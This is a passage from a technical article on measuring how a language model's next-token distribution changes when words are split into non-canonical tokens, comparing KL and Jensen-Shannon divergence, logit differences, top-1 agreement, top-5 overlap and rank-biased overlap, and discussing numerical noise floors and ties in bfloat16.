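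Nikolić and colleagues use the full vocabulary for their main results but describe another kind of truncation for some of their checks. They take the top k tokens of each distribution separately (k is 20, 40 or 60), rescale each list to add up to 1, and sum over the tokens in p's list. A token missing from q's list would have zero probability there and make the sum infinite, so they set its log-probability to −10, a probability of about 0.00005. They argue that the tail can be dropped because text-generation software samples from only a few leading tokens, so the rest have no effect on what the model writes.

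Leaving out the tail can make the KL too high or too low. Suppose the two leading tokens are the same after both inputs, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20 after the canonical input and 0.06 and 0.04 after the split. Rescaled, both lists are (0.6, 0.4), so the KL at k = 2 is 0. With an aggregated tail it is 0.51 nats, because the distribution is much less concentrated on those two tokens after the split. This is a serious gap for split words, since a flatter distribution is part of what went wrong after show + n.

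The fixed value of −10 can make the result too high. None of the top five tokens after "shown" is in the top five after show + n, so at k = 5 every term would use −10 and the result would be between 8.4 and 10 nats, compared with 4.51 for the published KL. At k = 60 the lists would probably share some tokens and the error would be smaller, but any token just below the cutoff would still get a probability that may be much too low.

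The choice seems to make little difference for ranking quantized models. On the Qwen models, the rank correlation between KL and benchmark scores was −0.73 with either 20 or 60 response tokens per position, and −0.72 with the full vocabulary on Wikipedia text. These similar correlations don't show that individual KL values are accurate, and comparing two splits depends on that accuracy, so the aggregated tail is the safer default.

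KL is harder to compute when an interface returns only the top 20 tokens after each prompt, because q's probability for some of p's tokens is unknown. The simplest sound method is to keep the tokens that appear in both lists and merge all others into the tail on both sides. This gives a lower bound on the full KL, but the bound is 0, and therefore useless, if the lists share no tokens. A missing token can be no likelier than the last one listed, and using this fact makes the bound somewhat tighter. For show + n, the three listed probabilities on each side imply a KL of at least 0.35 nats. The published value is 4.51, so a bound from such short lists can miss most of the change.

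### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the choice of direction by comparing both distributions with their average, m = ½(p + q):

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m).

JS divergence stays the same when p and q are swapped, and it has an upper limit. Since m is at least half of p everywhere, the ratio p/m can't exceed 2, and the same holds for q/m. JS is therefore at most log 2, which is 0.69 nats or 1 bit. It reaches this limit only when no token has nonzero probability under both distributions.

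In the three-token example, m is (0.74, 0.25, 0.01) and JS is 0.19 nats, or 0.27 bits. When B's probability after the split drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, JS rises only to 0.21 nats, while KL more than doubles. *Accuracy is Not Enough* uses JS and total variation for this stability, because a few mismatches at very low probabilities can dominate KL.

When changes are small, JS is about a quarter of KL, so the two rank pairs in nearly the same order and JS adds little. They differ when changes are large, because all severe failures get JS values just below its upper limit. KL is therefore better for measuring how badly the worst splits fail. JS suits comparisons of two non-canonical encodings, and averages that a few extreme words should not dominate. Neither measure accounts for meaning, and both require the probabilities of unlikely tokens as well as likely ones.

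### The logit difference between two chosen tokens

Interpretability researchers, who study which internal parts of a model produce a particular behaviour, often prefer a much narrower measure than KL divergence. They choose a right and a wrong answer and subtract the wrong answer's logit from the right answer's. This equals the difference in log-probability because the softmax denominator cancels.

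The preference comes from activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the technique with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the second with one component's values replaced by the saved ones. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that component probably carries information about the landmark. The paper compares several ways of measuring this change, including the logit difference and KL divergence from the unaltered run.

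They recommended the logit difference because it filters out irrelevant changes. In one of their tasks, the model completes a sentence in which John and Mary go to the office and John gives a book to someone, and the right answer is "Mary". A component that makes every name more likely raises "Mary" and "John" alike, so it would change KL but not the logit difference. Even so, they considered KL a reasonable choice for finding the parts of a model involved in a task. In their main experiment with swapped names, both measures identified two components that worked against the right answer, while the plain probability of the right answer missed one of them.

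Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, described KL as a good measure for comparing the full output, though it also records variation that may not be of interest. Where measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most, partly because the contributions of a model's components roughly add up in the logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

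That drawback matters less for split words, because the text is unchanged and any change in the predictions is of interest. Nobody could choose a sensible pair of tokens for each of thousands of isolated words, and a badly chosen pair can hide a large change. If the logits of "in" and "on" both fell by 3 after a split and no others changed, the difference between the two would stay the same, but the KL divergence would be 0.56 nats.

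The logit difference is a better choice for testing a specific hypothesis. For example, to test whether the model treats the "n" in show + n as the start of a new word, one could compare the logits of "ights" and "in" after both inputs. But Heimersheim and Nanda warn that damage to a model can shift the difference by itself. Anything that flattens the distribution brings the two logits closer together, whether or not the model treats the "n" as the start of "nights". One therefore has to check each token's log-probability separately to see whether "ights" has risen or "in" has only fallen.

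## Top-1 agreement: whether the most likely token stays the same

For one pair of prompts, top-1 agreement is 1 if the most likely token is the same after both inputs and 0 if it isn't. For n pairs, it is the share that agree:

(1/n) Σₖ 1[argmax pₖ = argmax qₖ].

argmax p is the most likely token under p, and the bracket equals 1 when the two tokens match. A flip is a change in the most likely token, so the flip rate is one minus the agreement rate. llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, reports the agreement rate as "Same top p" and estimates its uncertainty from the binomial distribution. For an agreement rate of 60 per cent over 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1000), or about 1.5 percentage points.

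Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so a program can find the most likely token without computing probabilities. It needs a rule for exact ties, which low-precision arithmetic can produce. Dividing all the logits by a temperature also preserves their order, so, as Felicio notes, every flip stays the same, whereas KL divergence depends on the temperature.

### Greedy and sampled output

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so top-1 agreement at the end of the prompts shows whether the next output token will be the same. In the middle of a prompt, the next token is already given, so a different top token there doesn't change any text by itself.

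After a single flip, the two runs continue from different texts, so everything that follows can change. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the small open model TinyLlama-1.1B on 100 maths problems in two 16-bit number formats. The outputs differed on 59 problems, and on 24 of those they also differed in length, in one case by 236 tokens. Agreement at one position doesn't rule out a flip at a later one.

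Top-1 agreement is less informative about sampled output. Total variation measures the change in sampled output directly: it is the share of sampled tokens that would still differ if the two runs coordinated their random choices as well as possible. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If their probabilities are 51 and 49 per cent after the canonical input and 49 and 51 per cent after the split, the most likely token changes, but the total variation is only 0.02. If they go from 95 and 5 per cent to 55 and 45 per cent, the most likely token stays the same, but the total variation is 0.40.

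In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them. Felicio explains that under greedy decoding, the larger model accepts a draft token exactly when the two models have the same most likely token. Under sampling, acceptance depends on the models' full distributions, and its probability is one minus the total variation distance between them.

### The margin

Whether a disturbance causes a flip depends on the margin, the gap between the two most likely tokens. After the canonical "shown", the margin between "in" and "on" is 12.3 percentage points in probability, or log(0.211/0.088) = 0.87 nats in log-probability. The log-probability margin equals the gap between the two tokens' logits.

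Let token 1 be the leader, with logit z₁, and let D again be the change in a logit between the two inputs. Token j overtakes the leader when

Dⱼ − D₁ > z₁ − zⱼ.

Whether two tokens swap places depends only on how much one changes relative to the other, so a relative change of 0.01 is enough to reverse a gap of 0.005. The new top token may not be the previous runner-up, because a token further down the list may gain more.

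Du and colleagues found that whether the output changed depended far more on the margin between the top two logits than on the amount of numerical error. Error built up through the network's layers whether or not the output changed. At the steps where the outputs first diverged, the median margin was about 0.00001, compared with about 5.9 at matched steps where they agreed. The error typically changed each logit by only about 0.026, so only near-ties were likely to flip. Splitting a word can change the logits much more, so it can change the top token even when the margin is wider.

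An experiment that widened the margins supports the same explanation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) studies flips when a model processes the same prompt alongside a different number of other prompts. Training for a larger gap between the top two logits reduced these flips by 35 per cent on a set of maths problems, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

Multiple-choice answers follow a similar pattern. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) measured the probability margin between a model's best and second-best answer options. For the chat version of Llama-2-70B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the average margin was 0.76 for correct answers and 0.43 for incorrect ones. One form of 4-bit quantization changed 5.0 per cent of the correct answers and 13.2 per cent of the incorrect ones. The paper's "flips" metric counts only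 changes from right to wrong or the reverse, so it leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) found that two unrelated kinds of compression, one applied to a model's weights and the other to its stored attention values, each changed roughly 40 per cent of tokens. The paper hypothesises that the gap between the top two tokens in maths and code is usually only 1 to 3 logits. It also proposes that once a disturbance is that large, contested tokens flip about half the time and the flip rate levels off, whatever caused the disturbance. This can't be a general ceiling, since Felicio found that 94 to 100 per cent of leading tokens changed when models had only 2 bits per weight. But the flip rate does depend on the gaps in the test material as well as on the disturbance. A list full of words like "corpor", with one dominant continuation, will tend to produce higher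 agreement than a list of words with many plausible continuations.

### The smallest KL divergence that can cause a flip

The margin also determines how large KL(p ‖ q) must be before a flip is possible. Let the two leading tokens have probabilities a and b under p, with a > b, and let s = a + b. Suppose that every other token keeps its probability, so that the leading pair still shares s. If the leader now gets a fraction x of s and the runner-up gets the rest, then

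KL(p ‖ q) = a log(a / (sx)) + b log(b / (s(1 − x))).

This is zero when x = a/s, its original value, and grows steadily as x falls. The two tokens draw level at x = ½, where each has probability s/2 and

KL(p ‖ q) = a log(2a/s) + b log(2b/s).

Changing the other tokens too can't lower this figure. KL is the sum of three nonnegative parts: the change in the pair's total probability, the change in how the pair shares it, and the change among the remaining tokens. Leaving the remaining tokens unchanged makes the first and third parts zero and doesn't affect the second. A less likely rival requires a larger KL, because the derivative of the formula with respect to b is log(2b/s), which is negative. The figure is therefore the minimum KL for any flip. For narrow margins, it is roughly (a − b)²/(2s), so halving the margin cuts the required KL to about a quarter.

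Applied to "median", where "household" has 10.6 per cent and "income" 6.1 per cent, the formula gives

0.106 log(0.212/0.167) + 0.061 log(0.122/0.167) ≈ 0.006 nats.

For "corpor", where "ate" has 82.9 per cent and "ation" 6.0 per cent, it gives

0.829 log(1.658/0.889) + 0.060 log(0.120/0.889) ≈ 0.40 nats.

The table compares this minimum with the measured KL for the better split of each of the five words in Busigin and Pinter's table. Busigin and Pinter do not report the margins or minimums, which are calculated here from their published percentages.

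| Split | Top two after canonical input | Margin (nats) | Minimum KL for a flip | Measured KL | Most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cor + por | 82.9%, 6.0% | 2.63 | 0.40 | 0.01 | "ate", unchanged |
| sh + own | 21.1%, 8.8% | 0.87 | 0.026 | 0.06 | "in", unchanged |
| med + ian | 10.6%, 6.1% | 0.55 | 0.006 | 0.31 | "household" becomes "et" |
| g + ender | 10.8%, 6.5% | 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.05 | comma, unchanged |
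| c + ried | 13.4%, 10.4% | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.27 | "out", unchanged |

For cor + por, the measured KL is far below the minimum needed for a flip, so the KL value alone proves that the most likely token stayed the same. In the other four rows, the KL is high enough for a flip, but only med + ian has one. The KL for c + ried is over a hundred times the minimum, yet "out" is still the most likely token. A KL above the minimum doesn't make a flip likely, because the change may fall on other tokens or even increase the top token's lead.

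Felicio proves a similar limit for total variation, which must be at least half the probability margin for the top token to change. This is because the old top token's loss in probability and the new one's gain must add up to at least the margin, and neither can exceed the total variation. The minimum total variation is 0.38 for "corpor" and about 0.02 for "median".

*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proves a corresponding result for the other direction of divergence and uses it to show when a disturbance can't change an image classifier's answer. The result is for Rényi divergence, which has KL as a limiting case. In that limit, a flip requires KL(q ‖ p) to be at least −log(1 − (√a − √b)²), which is again about 0.006 nats for "median" but 0.59 for "corpor".

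When an interface returns only sampled text, the minimum KL can be used to estimate how many samples are needed to identify the most likely token. In *Sequential Mode Estimation with Oracle Queries*, Shah, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) use the same construction, with the two highest probabilities set to their average, to derive a lower bound. If a method works for every distribution and errs with probability at most δ, the average number of samples it needs is at least log(1/(2.4δ)) divided by the minimum KL. At an error rate of 5 per cent, this bound is about 345 samples for "median" but only 5 or 6 for "corpor".

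### Does the flip after med + ian matter?

The flip for "median" reflects a large change in the probabilities, even though its margin is narrow. "Household" fell from 10.6 per cent after the canonical input to at most 3.8 per cent after med + ian, where it is no longer among the top three. "Et" wasn't among the top three after the canonical input, so it rose from at most 5.7 per cent to 8.5. The odds of "household" against "et" changed by a factor of at least four. "Income", the old runner-up, is still in second place, so the top two tokens didn't simply swap.

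With greedy decoding, the model clearly treats the two inputs differently. It would continue the canonical input with "household" and the split one with "et", which isn't an obvious continuation of "median". The change in top token matters less with sampling, because even after the canonical input, the model would choose something other than "household" about nine times in ten.

The internal states for med + ian are also close, with a canonicity of 0.92. The other split, media + n, has a canonicity of 0.26 and a KL of 5.85, and the model most often continues it with "ation", apparently treating the "n" as the start of "nation". The med + ian split seems to change the predictions moderately without preventing the model from recognising the word. Top-1 agreement is 0 for both splits, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

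### Changes that top-1 agreement doesn't detect

The most likely token can stay the same even when its probability falls. A comma is the most likely token after both "gender" and g + ender, but its probability falls from 10.8 to 7.0 per cent. Its lead over the second most likely token shrinks from 4.3 percentage points to 0.4, so a small further disturbance could change which token is most likely. The agreement is only weak evidence that the model processes g + ender as the word "gender", because a comma is a likely continuation of many words.

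Changes below the top rank don't affect top-1 agreement either. After c + ried, "out" rises from 13.4 to 14.8 per cent, while "the" falls from 10.4 to 4.0 per cent. Top-1 agreement is 1 because "out" is still the most likely token. The overall change is similar in size to the one for med + ian (a measured KL of 0.27 compared with 0.31), but top-1 agreement there is 0.

### Reporting more than a yes or no

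One remedy is to report the margins before and after each flip. *JuDi* (2026), a paper on a more permissive form of speculative decoding, shows that when the top token changes, the logit difference between the old and new top tokens must shift by at least the sum of the two margins. For med + ian, the margin is 0.55 nats before the split and 0.49 after it, so the difference shifted by at least 1.04 nats. If both margins were close to zero, a very small disturbance could have caused the flip.

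An experimenter can also count only the flips above a set margin. If the aim is only to remove near-ties, the threshold can be very low. Du and colleagues recalculated steps at higher precision when the logit gap was below 0.001, which was the case for only 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of steps. A higher threshold requires judging which changes matter, so the experimenter should choose it before seeing the results and report the unfiltered count as well.

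Applying the threshold only to the canonical margin can discard serious failures. The canonical margin for "cried" is 0.25 nats, so a threshold of 0.4 would exclude the word. But after the split cr + ied, the model gives "ie" a probability of 41.8 per cent and the next most likely token only 3.9 per cent. The two margins sum to 2.6 nats, so applying the threshold to their sum would keep this flip.

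Another simple option is to report the new rank of the original top token. A fall to second place may be a near-tie, while a fall to 500th place means that the token is no longer a likely prediction. Rank can exaggerate the change when the new distribution is flat, as after show + n, because a small difference in probability can then separate tokens by many places, so it is best to report the token's new probability too. For "household", this would show whether the probability fell to just below 3.8 per cent or almost to zero.

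## Top-5 overlap: whether the same tokens lead

Top-5 overlap is the number of tokens that appear in both top-five lists, in any order, divided by five:

|Top5(p) ∩ Top5(q)| / 5.

For a single pair of prompts, top-5 overlap can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The same formula gives top-1 agreement when each list has only one token.

Top-5 overlap is easy to confuse with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. Two lists of k tokens that share X of them contain 2k − X distinct tokens, so the index is X/(2k − X). *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) uses this formula to compare sets of ten attention heads, which are components of a transformer.

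| Shared tokens | Top-5 overlap | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Readers need to know which of the two measures a report uses, because they can't convert an average from one to the other. If one pair of lists shares all five tokens and another shares none, the average is 0.50 on both measures. If one pair shares three tokens and the other shares two, the average overlap is still 0.50, but the average Jaccard index is 0.34. The Jaccard index also drops most with the first lost token. Going from five shared tokens to four lowers it by 0.33, while going from one to none lowers it by only 0.11. The first loss is often the least important, since it may come from a near-tie for fifth place. The Jaccard index is more useful when the two lists differ in length.

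### What the overlap adds

If "in" and "on" only swapped ranks after "shown", top-1 agreement would be 0, but top-5 overlap would still be 1 because the top five tokens would be the same.

Top-5 overlap also distinguishes between the two splits of "median", which top-1 agreement could not do. Two of the original top five tokens are still in the top five after med + ian, but none are after media + n.

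Busigin and Pinter give the following results for "gender" and "cried".

| Input | Three most likely next tokens | KL divergence | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| gender (canonical) | comma 10.8%, "and" 6.5%, "equality" 6.1% | – | – |
| g + ender | comma 7.0%, hyphen 6.6%, "equality" 5.1% | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| ge + nder | "8" 8.3%, "k" 6.1%, hyphen 4.5% | 3.85 | 0.20 |
| cried (canonical) | "out" 13.4%, comma 10.4%, "the" 10.4% | – | – |
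| c + ried | "out" 14.8%, comma 6.6%, "the" 4.0% | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| cr + ied | "ie" 41.8%, "it" 3.9%, "e" 3.0% | 4.26 | 0 |

For g + ender, the overlap of 1.00 means that the same five tokens lead after both inputs, though their order changed. The hyphen must therefore have been fourth or fifth after the canonical "gender", and "and" must have dropped to fourth or fifth after the split.

The only top-5 token that ge + nder shares with the canonical input is the hyphen, assuming that both hyphens are the same vocabulary entry. A hyphen can follow almost any word or fragment, so the overlap of 0.20 is poor evidence that the model partly recognised "gender". Even unrelated words can share such tokens, so low scores need to be compared with a baseline.

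For c + ried, the three leading tokens stay the same, so the single replacement is in fourth or fifth place. Most of the KL divergence also comes from tokens below the top three. In the breakdown into nonnegative terms, "out", the comma and "the" together contribute about 0.05 of the 0.27 nats. The overlap doesn't show whether the rest comes from one large change or many small ones. After cr + ied, none of the original five tokens remains in the top five.

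### What it leaves out

The overlap doesn't measure the tokens' order or their probabilities. *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) cautions, about lists of 16 tokens, that two models can have the same candidates but give them different probabilities. For example, the comma's probability falls after g + ender, but the overlap stays the same.

Top-5 overlap also leaves out everything from sixth place down, and the cutoff can add noise. If the fifth and sixth tokens have probabilities of 3.01 and 3.00 per cent, a tiny disturbance can swap them and lower the overlap by 0.2, the same amount as if the fifth token had dropped to 5,000th place. Averaging over many words reduces this noise, but a difference of 0.2 for a single word means little without the probabilities around the cutoff.

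### Peaked and flat distributions

The meaning of an overlap also depends on how much probability each of the five tokens has. Suppose one token has 99 per cent after both prompts. The other four share at most 1 per cent. If all four changed, the overlap would fall to 0.2, but at most 1 per cent of sampled tokens would differ.

In a flat distribution, the top five tokens hold too little of the total probability. The top three after "gender" add up to 23.4 per cent, and the fourth and fifth can't be larger than the third, so the top five hold at most 35.6 per cent. Even an overlap of 1.00 therefore doesn't measure how the other 64 per cent or more changed. After show + n, the top five hold at most 15.4 per cent.

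Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) give an example of peaked distributions in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text and learns from a teacher model's predictions at each step. In a successful run on maths problems, the overlap between the two models' top 16 tokens, averaged over positions, rose from about 72 to over 91 per cent. The shared tokens carried 97 to 99 per cent of both models' probability throughout. At the start, therefore, more than a quarter of the tokens in each list were not shared, but they held at most about 3 per cent of the probability.

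*Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) interprets a higher overlap as agreement on which tokens are plausible. That interpretation works only if the tokens in the lists are plausible. In a very peaked distribution, the lower places can go to tokens that neither model is likely to produce.

### Weighting the overlap by probability

One remedy is to add up the probabilities of the shared tokens. If I is the set of tokens in both lists, the two sums are

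Σ_(i in I) pᵢ and Σ_(i in I) qᵢ.

*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) calls this quantity overlap mass. It uses lists of 16 tokens and does not rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Rescaling would hide how much of the distribution the shared tokens cover. For g + ender, the overlap mass is between 23 and 36 per cent under p and between 19 and 29 per cent under q. These ranges follow from the published top three and the fact that all five tokens are shared.

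Plain overlap and overlap mass can move in opposite directions. Li and colleagues trained one student on the prompts used to train its teacher, and another on different maths prompts. The first student had lower overlap with the teacher throughout, but put substantially more probability on the shared tokens. They concluded that this student and the teacher agreed better on the tokens that mattered most. The first student also scored higher on the test problems.

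However, Li and colleagues report that the student's distributions had also become much more concentrated. A concentrated distribution puts more probability on a few leading tokens, whether or not it has moved closer to the teacher's. Some of the rise in overlap mass may therefore come from this concentration.

Overlap mass also misses changes in individual tokens' probabilities that leave the total the same. If two tokens with probabilities of 60 and 30 per cent swap them, both sums stay at 90 per cent. Adding up the smaller of pᵢ and qᵢ for each token corrects this. The result is 60 per cent for these two tokens, or 70 per cent over the whole vocabulary if the remaining 10 per cent is unchanged. The sum over the whole vocabulary equals one minus the total variation, so total variation provides a probability-weighted measure of overlap that needs no cutoff.

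### The choice of k

The choice of five tokens is arbitrary. The distillation papers use 16, and *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) uses the ten most probable words of each topic to compare topics that software extracted from documents. Studies that rely on OpenAI's interface can list at most 20 tokens, because it limits log-probabilities to 20.

A longer list makes the steps between possible overlap scores smaller and covers more of a flat distribution. In a peaked distribution, it mostly adds tokens with very little probability. The top three tokens after "corpor" hold 93 per cent of the probability, so the next 13 would average at most about half a per cent each. The overlap also depends on k, and it would always be 1 if each list held the whole vocabulary, so results for different values of k are not directly comparable.

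Li and colleagues varied how many leading tokens the training signal included. They found that using only one was clearly worse and that going beyond four brought negligible further gains. This suggests that a few leading tokens are enough to train a student, but not that four or five are enough to measure how similar two distributions are.

The length of the list could instead depend on the distribution, for example by taking the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 90 per cent. The list would be short for "corpor" and long for "gender". The two inputs would often have lists of different lengths, so the Jaccard index would be the natural choice. A very flat distribution could produce a list of thousands of tokens, too long to be much use as a summary.

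### Taking order into account

Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, considered plain overlap inadequate for search results because two top-10 lists with the same items in opposite order would count as "very close". One of their solutions is to measure the overlap at every depth (the top item, then the top two, and so on) and combine the results. If two items swap places, the overlap then falls at the depths between their positions.

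Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, is a weighted version of this idea. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, developed it for rankings that may be incomplete or share only some items, and in which the first places matter most. Let A_d be the share of tokens that the two lists have in common among their first d. Then

RBO = (1 − φ) Σ_d φ^(d−1) A_d,

where d runs from 1 upwards and φ is a number between 0 and 1. A small φ puts most of the weight on the first few places, while a large one spreads it further down.

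The lists for g + ender are an example. The order of the fourth and fifth tokens is not published, so suppose that the hyphen and "and" swap second and fourth place and that the fifth token, X, stays the same.

| Depth d | Canonical | g + ender | Shared so far | A_d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | comma | comma | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | "and" | hyphen | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | "equality" | "equality" | 2 | 0.67 |
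| 4 | hyphen | "and" | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | X | X | 5 | 1.00 |

With φ = 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.03125, and the weighted sum is 0.80. The remaining weight of 0.03 belongs to places below the fifth. If agreement there is the same as at depth five, RBO is 0.83. With φ = 0.9, the lower places would have 59 per cent of the weight, so the result would depend mostly on that assumption. Longer lists avoid this problem when the full distributions are available.

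Fagin and colleagues also adapt Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each item moves between the two lists. An item missing from one list is placed just below the end of that list, here in sixth place. For g + ender, "and" and the hyphen each move two places, so the distance is 4. Two lists with no tokens in common have a distance of 30.

For comparison, suppose c + ried keeps the first four tokens in order and replaces only the fifth. One token then moves from fifth place to sixth and another from sixth to fifth, which gives a footrule distance of 2.

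| Measure | g + ender | c + ried | Closer to canonical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 overlap | 1.00 | 0.80 | g + ender |
| RBO (φ = 0.5) | 0.83 | 0.99 | c + ried |
| Footrule distance | 4 | 2 | c + ried |
| KL divergence | 0.05 | 0.27 | g + ender |

The two measures that use order both favour c + ried, while KL divergence agrees with plain overlap. They differ because the tokens that change places after "gender" have similar probabilities. "And" leads "equality" by only 0.4 percentage points after the canonical input, so a small disturbance can reverse their order. After c + ried, "the" loses more than half of its probability but stays in third place.

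A third method, based on Kendall's tau, counts the pairs of tokens that the two lists put in opposite order. The count is 3 for g + ender and 1 for c + ried, so the lists for c + ried again agree more closely. Fagin and colleagues prove that their versions of the footrule and Kendall's tau stay within constant multiples of each other, so choosing between them matters less than deciding to use ranks at all.

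Measures based on order also need a rule for tied tokens. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) found that sorting tied search results by document number makes two rankings look more alike than they are, because the tied items appear in the same order in both. Sorting tied tokens by vocabulary number would have the same effect. The paper describes a version of RBO that averages over all possible orders of the tied items. The free Python toolkit from *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) includes this version.

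For split words, an experimenter usually has the probabilities, and plain top-5 overlap and the overlap mass are together easier to interpret than RBO. RBO is more useful when only the ranking is available or when the order of the leading tokens matters.

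## Numerical error, ties and baselines

A KL divergence of 0.06 or a top-5 overlap of 0.20 is hard to judge without two reference values for the same measure. The noise floor is the difference between two runs that ought to match, and the shuffled-pair baseline is the score for two unrelated words.

### The noise floor

The noise floor can be measured by running the canonical input twice and scoring one run against the other with all three measures. The two runs should not use identical settings, because the software will often repeat exactly the same arithmetic and give a KL of 0. That could understate the noise in the real comparison, where the split input is one token longer and a graphics processor (GPU) may carry out the same calculation differently for inputs of different sizes.

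The second run should therefore change something that ought not to affect the predictions, such as the batch size (the number of inputs the GPU processes together) or whether caching is used. With caching, the software feeds in the tokens one at a time and stores intermediate results for the earlier ones, instead of processing the whole input in one pass.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, made these comparisons on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, at 2,048 positions of Wikipedia text. Their reference was a full pass at batch size 8. They used the 32-bit number format FP32 and two 16-bit formats, FP16 and bfloat16 (BF16). BF16 covers a wider range of numbers than FP16 but keeps fewer significant digits.

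| Format | Change from the reference run | KL (nats) | Most likely token differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | batch size 1 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0% |
| FP32 | cached | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0% |
| FP16 | batch size 1 | 0.000018 | 0.29% |
| FP16 | cached | 0.000018 | 0.34% |
| BF16 | batch size 1 | 0.0011 | 2.00% |
| BF16 | cached | 0.0011 | 1.90% |
| BF16 | different attention code | 0.039 | 8.01% |

Of the two 16-bit formats, BF16 has a measured KL floor about 61 times as high as FP16's, close to the 64 times that theory predicts. BF16 rounds eight times as coarsely, and for small changes in the logits, KL grows with the square of the change.

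In BF16, the KL of 0.01 for cor + por would be about nine times the floor for batch size or caching, and the 4.51 for show + n about 4,000 times. The last row is more worrying because its KL of 0.039 is close to the 0.05 for g + ender. It compares two programs for the attention step, in which the model combines information from different positions. The same change of program in FP32 gives only 6.1 × 10⁻¹¹, so rounding causes the difference. Both inputs should therefore use the same software, hardware and number format. Du and colleagues found that switching between BF16 and FP16 alone changed the greedy output for 49 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

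The noise floor also limits top-1 agreement. If the most likely token changes at 2 per cent of positions between two runs of the same input, about 98 per cent is the highest agreement rate to expect between two near-identical prompts.

These figures are averages over running text in one model, so the experimenter should measure the floor again on the words and model under study. Single values vary around the average, so comparing a split's KL with a high percentile of the floor, such as the 95th, is safer than comparing it with the mean. When the split word is in a sentence, any difference at the positions before it is another check on the numerical error.

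### Rounding and the order of addition

A computer keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the result of most additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. In BF16, for example, the numbers from 256 to 512 go up in steps of 2. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 has no effect either. But if the computer adds the two 1s first, the total is 258.

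A forward pass includes many sums with thousands of terms, and a GPU divides each of these among parallel workers. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on making model outputs repeatable, explains why the order of addition varies. Servers process requests in batches, so the same request may be grouped with different ones each time, and GPU programs choose how to divide a sum based on the size of the input. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists further causes. Some programs combine partial sums in an order that depends on the timing of the workers, and a model spread over several GPUs also has to add up the partial results from each.

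Numerical error can have a large effect on generated text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy outputs across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The outputs differed between settings in BF16, while FP32 brought the variation in accuracy close to zero.

Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, isolated the effect of caching on three models solving maths problems. In FP16, the cached and uncached runs produced different text in all 31,500 pairs. In FP32, no token changed and the KL divergence was about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which points to rounding as the cause of the FP16 differences.

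Measuring a noise floor requires the same text in both runs at every position. Chodavarapu and Xu's FP16 runs did not meet this requirement, because each run generated up to 128 tokens of its own text. The KL averaged over those steps was between 10 and 13 nats, hundreds of thousands of times the value that Yang and colleagues found. Most of that average probably reflects the different text that follows the first flip, not numerical error.

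### Ties in bfloat16

Coarse rounding can also give two tokens exactly the same logit. BF16 numbers are 0.0625 apart between 8 and 16, 0.125 apart between 16 and 32, and 0.25 apart between 32 and 64. Felicio reports that BF16 logits have this spacing, and that the two most likely tokens were exactly tied at 0.15 to 6.21 per cent of greedy steps, depending on the model and text, with a median of 1.16 per cent.

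In the published figures for "cried", the comma and "the" both have a probability of 10.4 per cent, so their log-probabilities differ by at most 0.01 nats. BF16 logits of 8 or more are at least 0.0625 apart unless they are equal, and a gap of 0.0625 would separate 10.4 from 9.8 per cent. If the model produced such logits here, the two tokens were exactly tied for second place.

When two tokens tie for first place on the first prompt, the software has to return one of them, often the one with the lower vocabulary number. If the other token has a tiny lead on the second prompt, top-1 agreement is 0 even though the probabilities have barely changed. A tie between the fifth and sixth tokens can affect top-5 overlap in the same way. Such ties are probably more common than ties for first place, because probabilities tend to be closer together further down the list. KL divergence doesn't depend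 on how the tokens are ranked, so ties affect it much less.

The remedy is to calculate the output layer, the final matrix that produces the logits, in FP32 and to keep the logits in FP32. Felicio did this for 42 of the 54 combinations of model and text before analysing margins. Converting BF16 logits to FP32 afterwards doesn't restore the lost digits.

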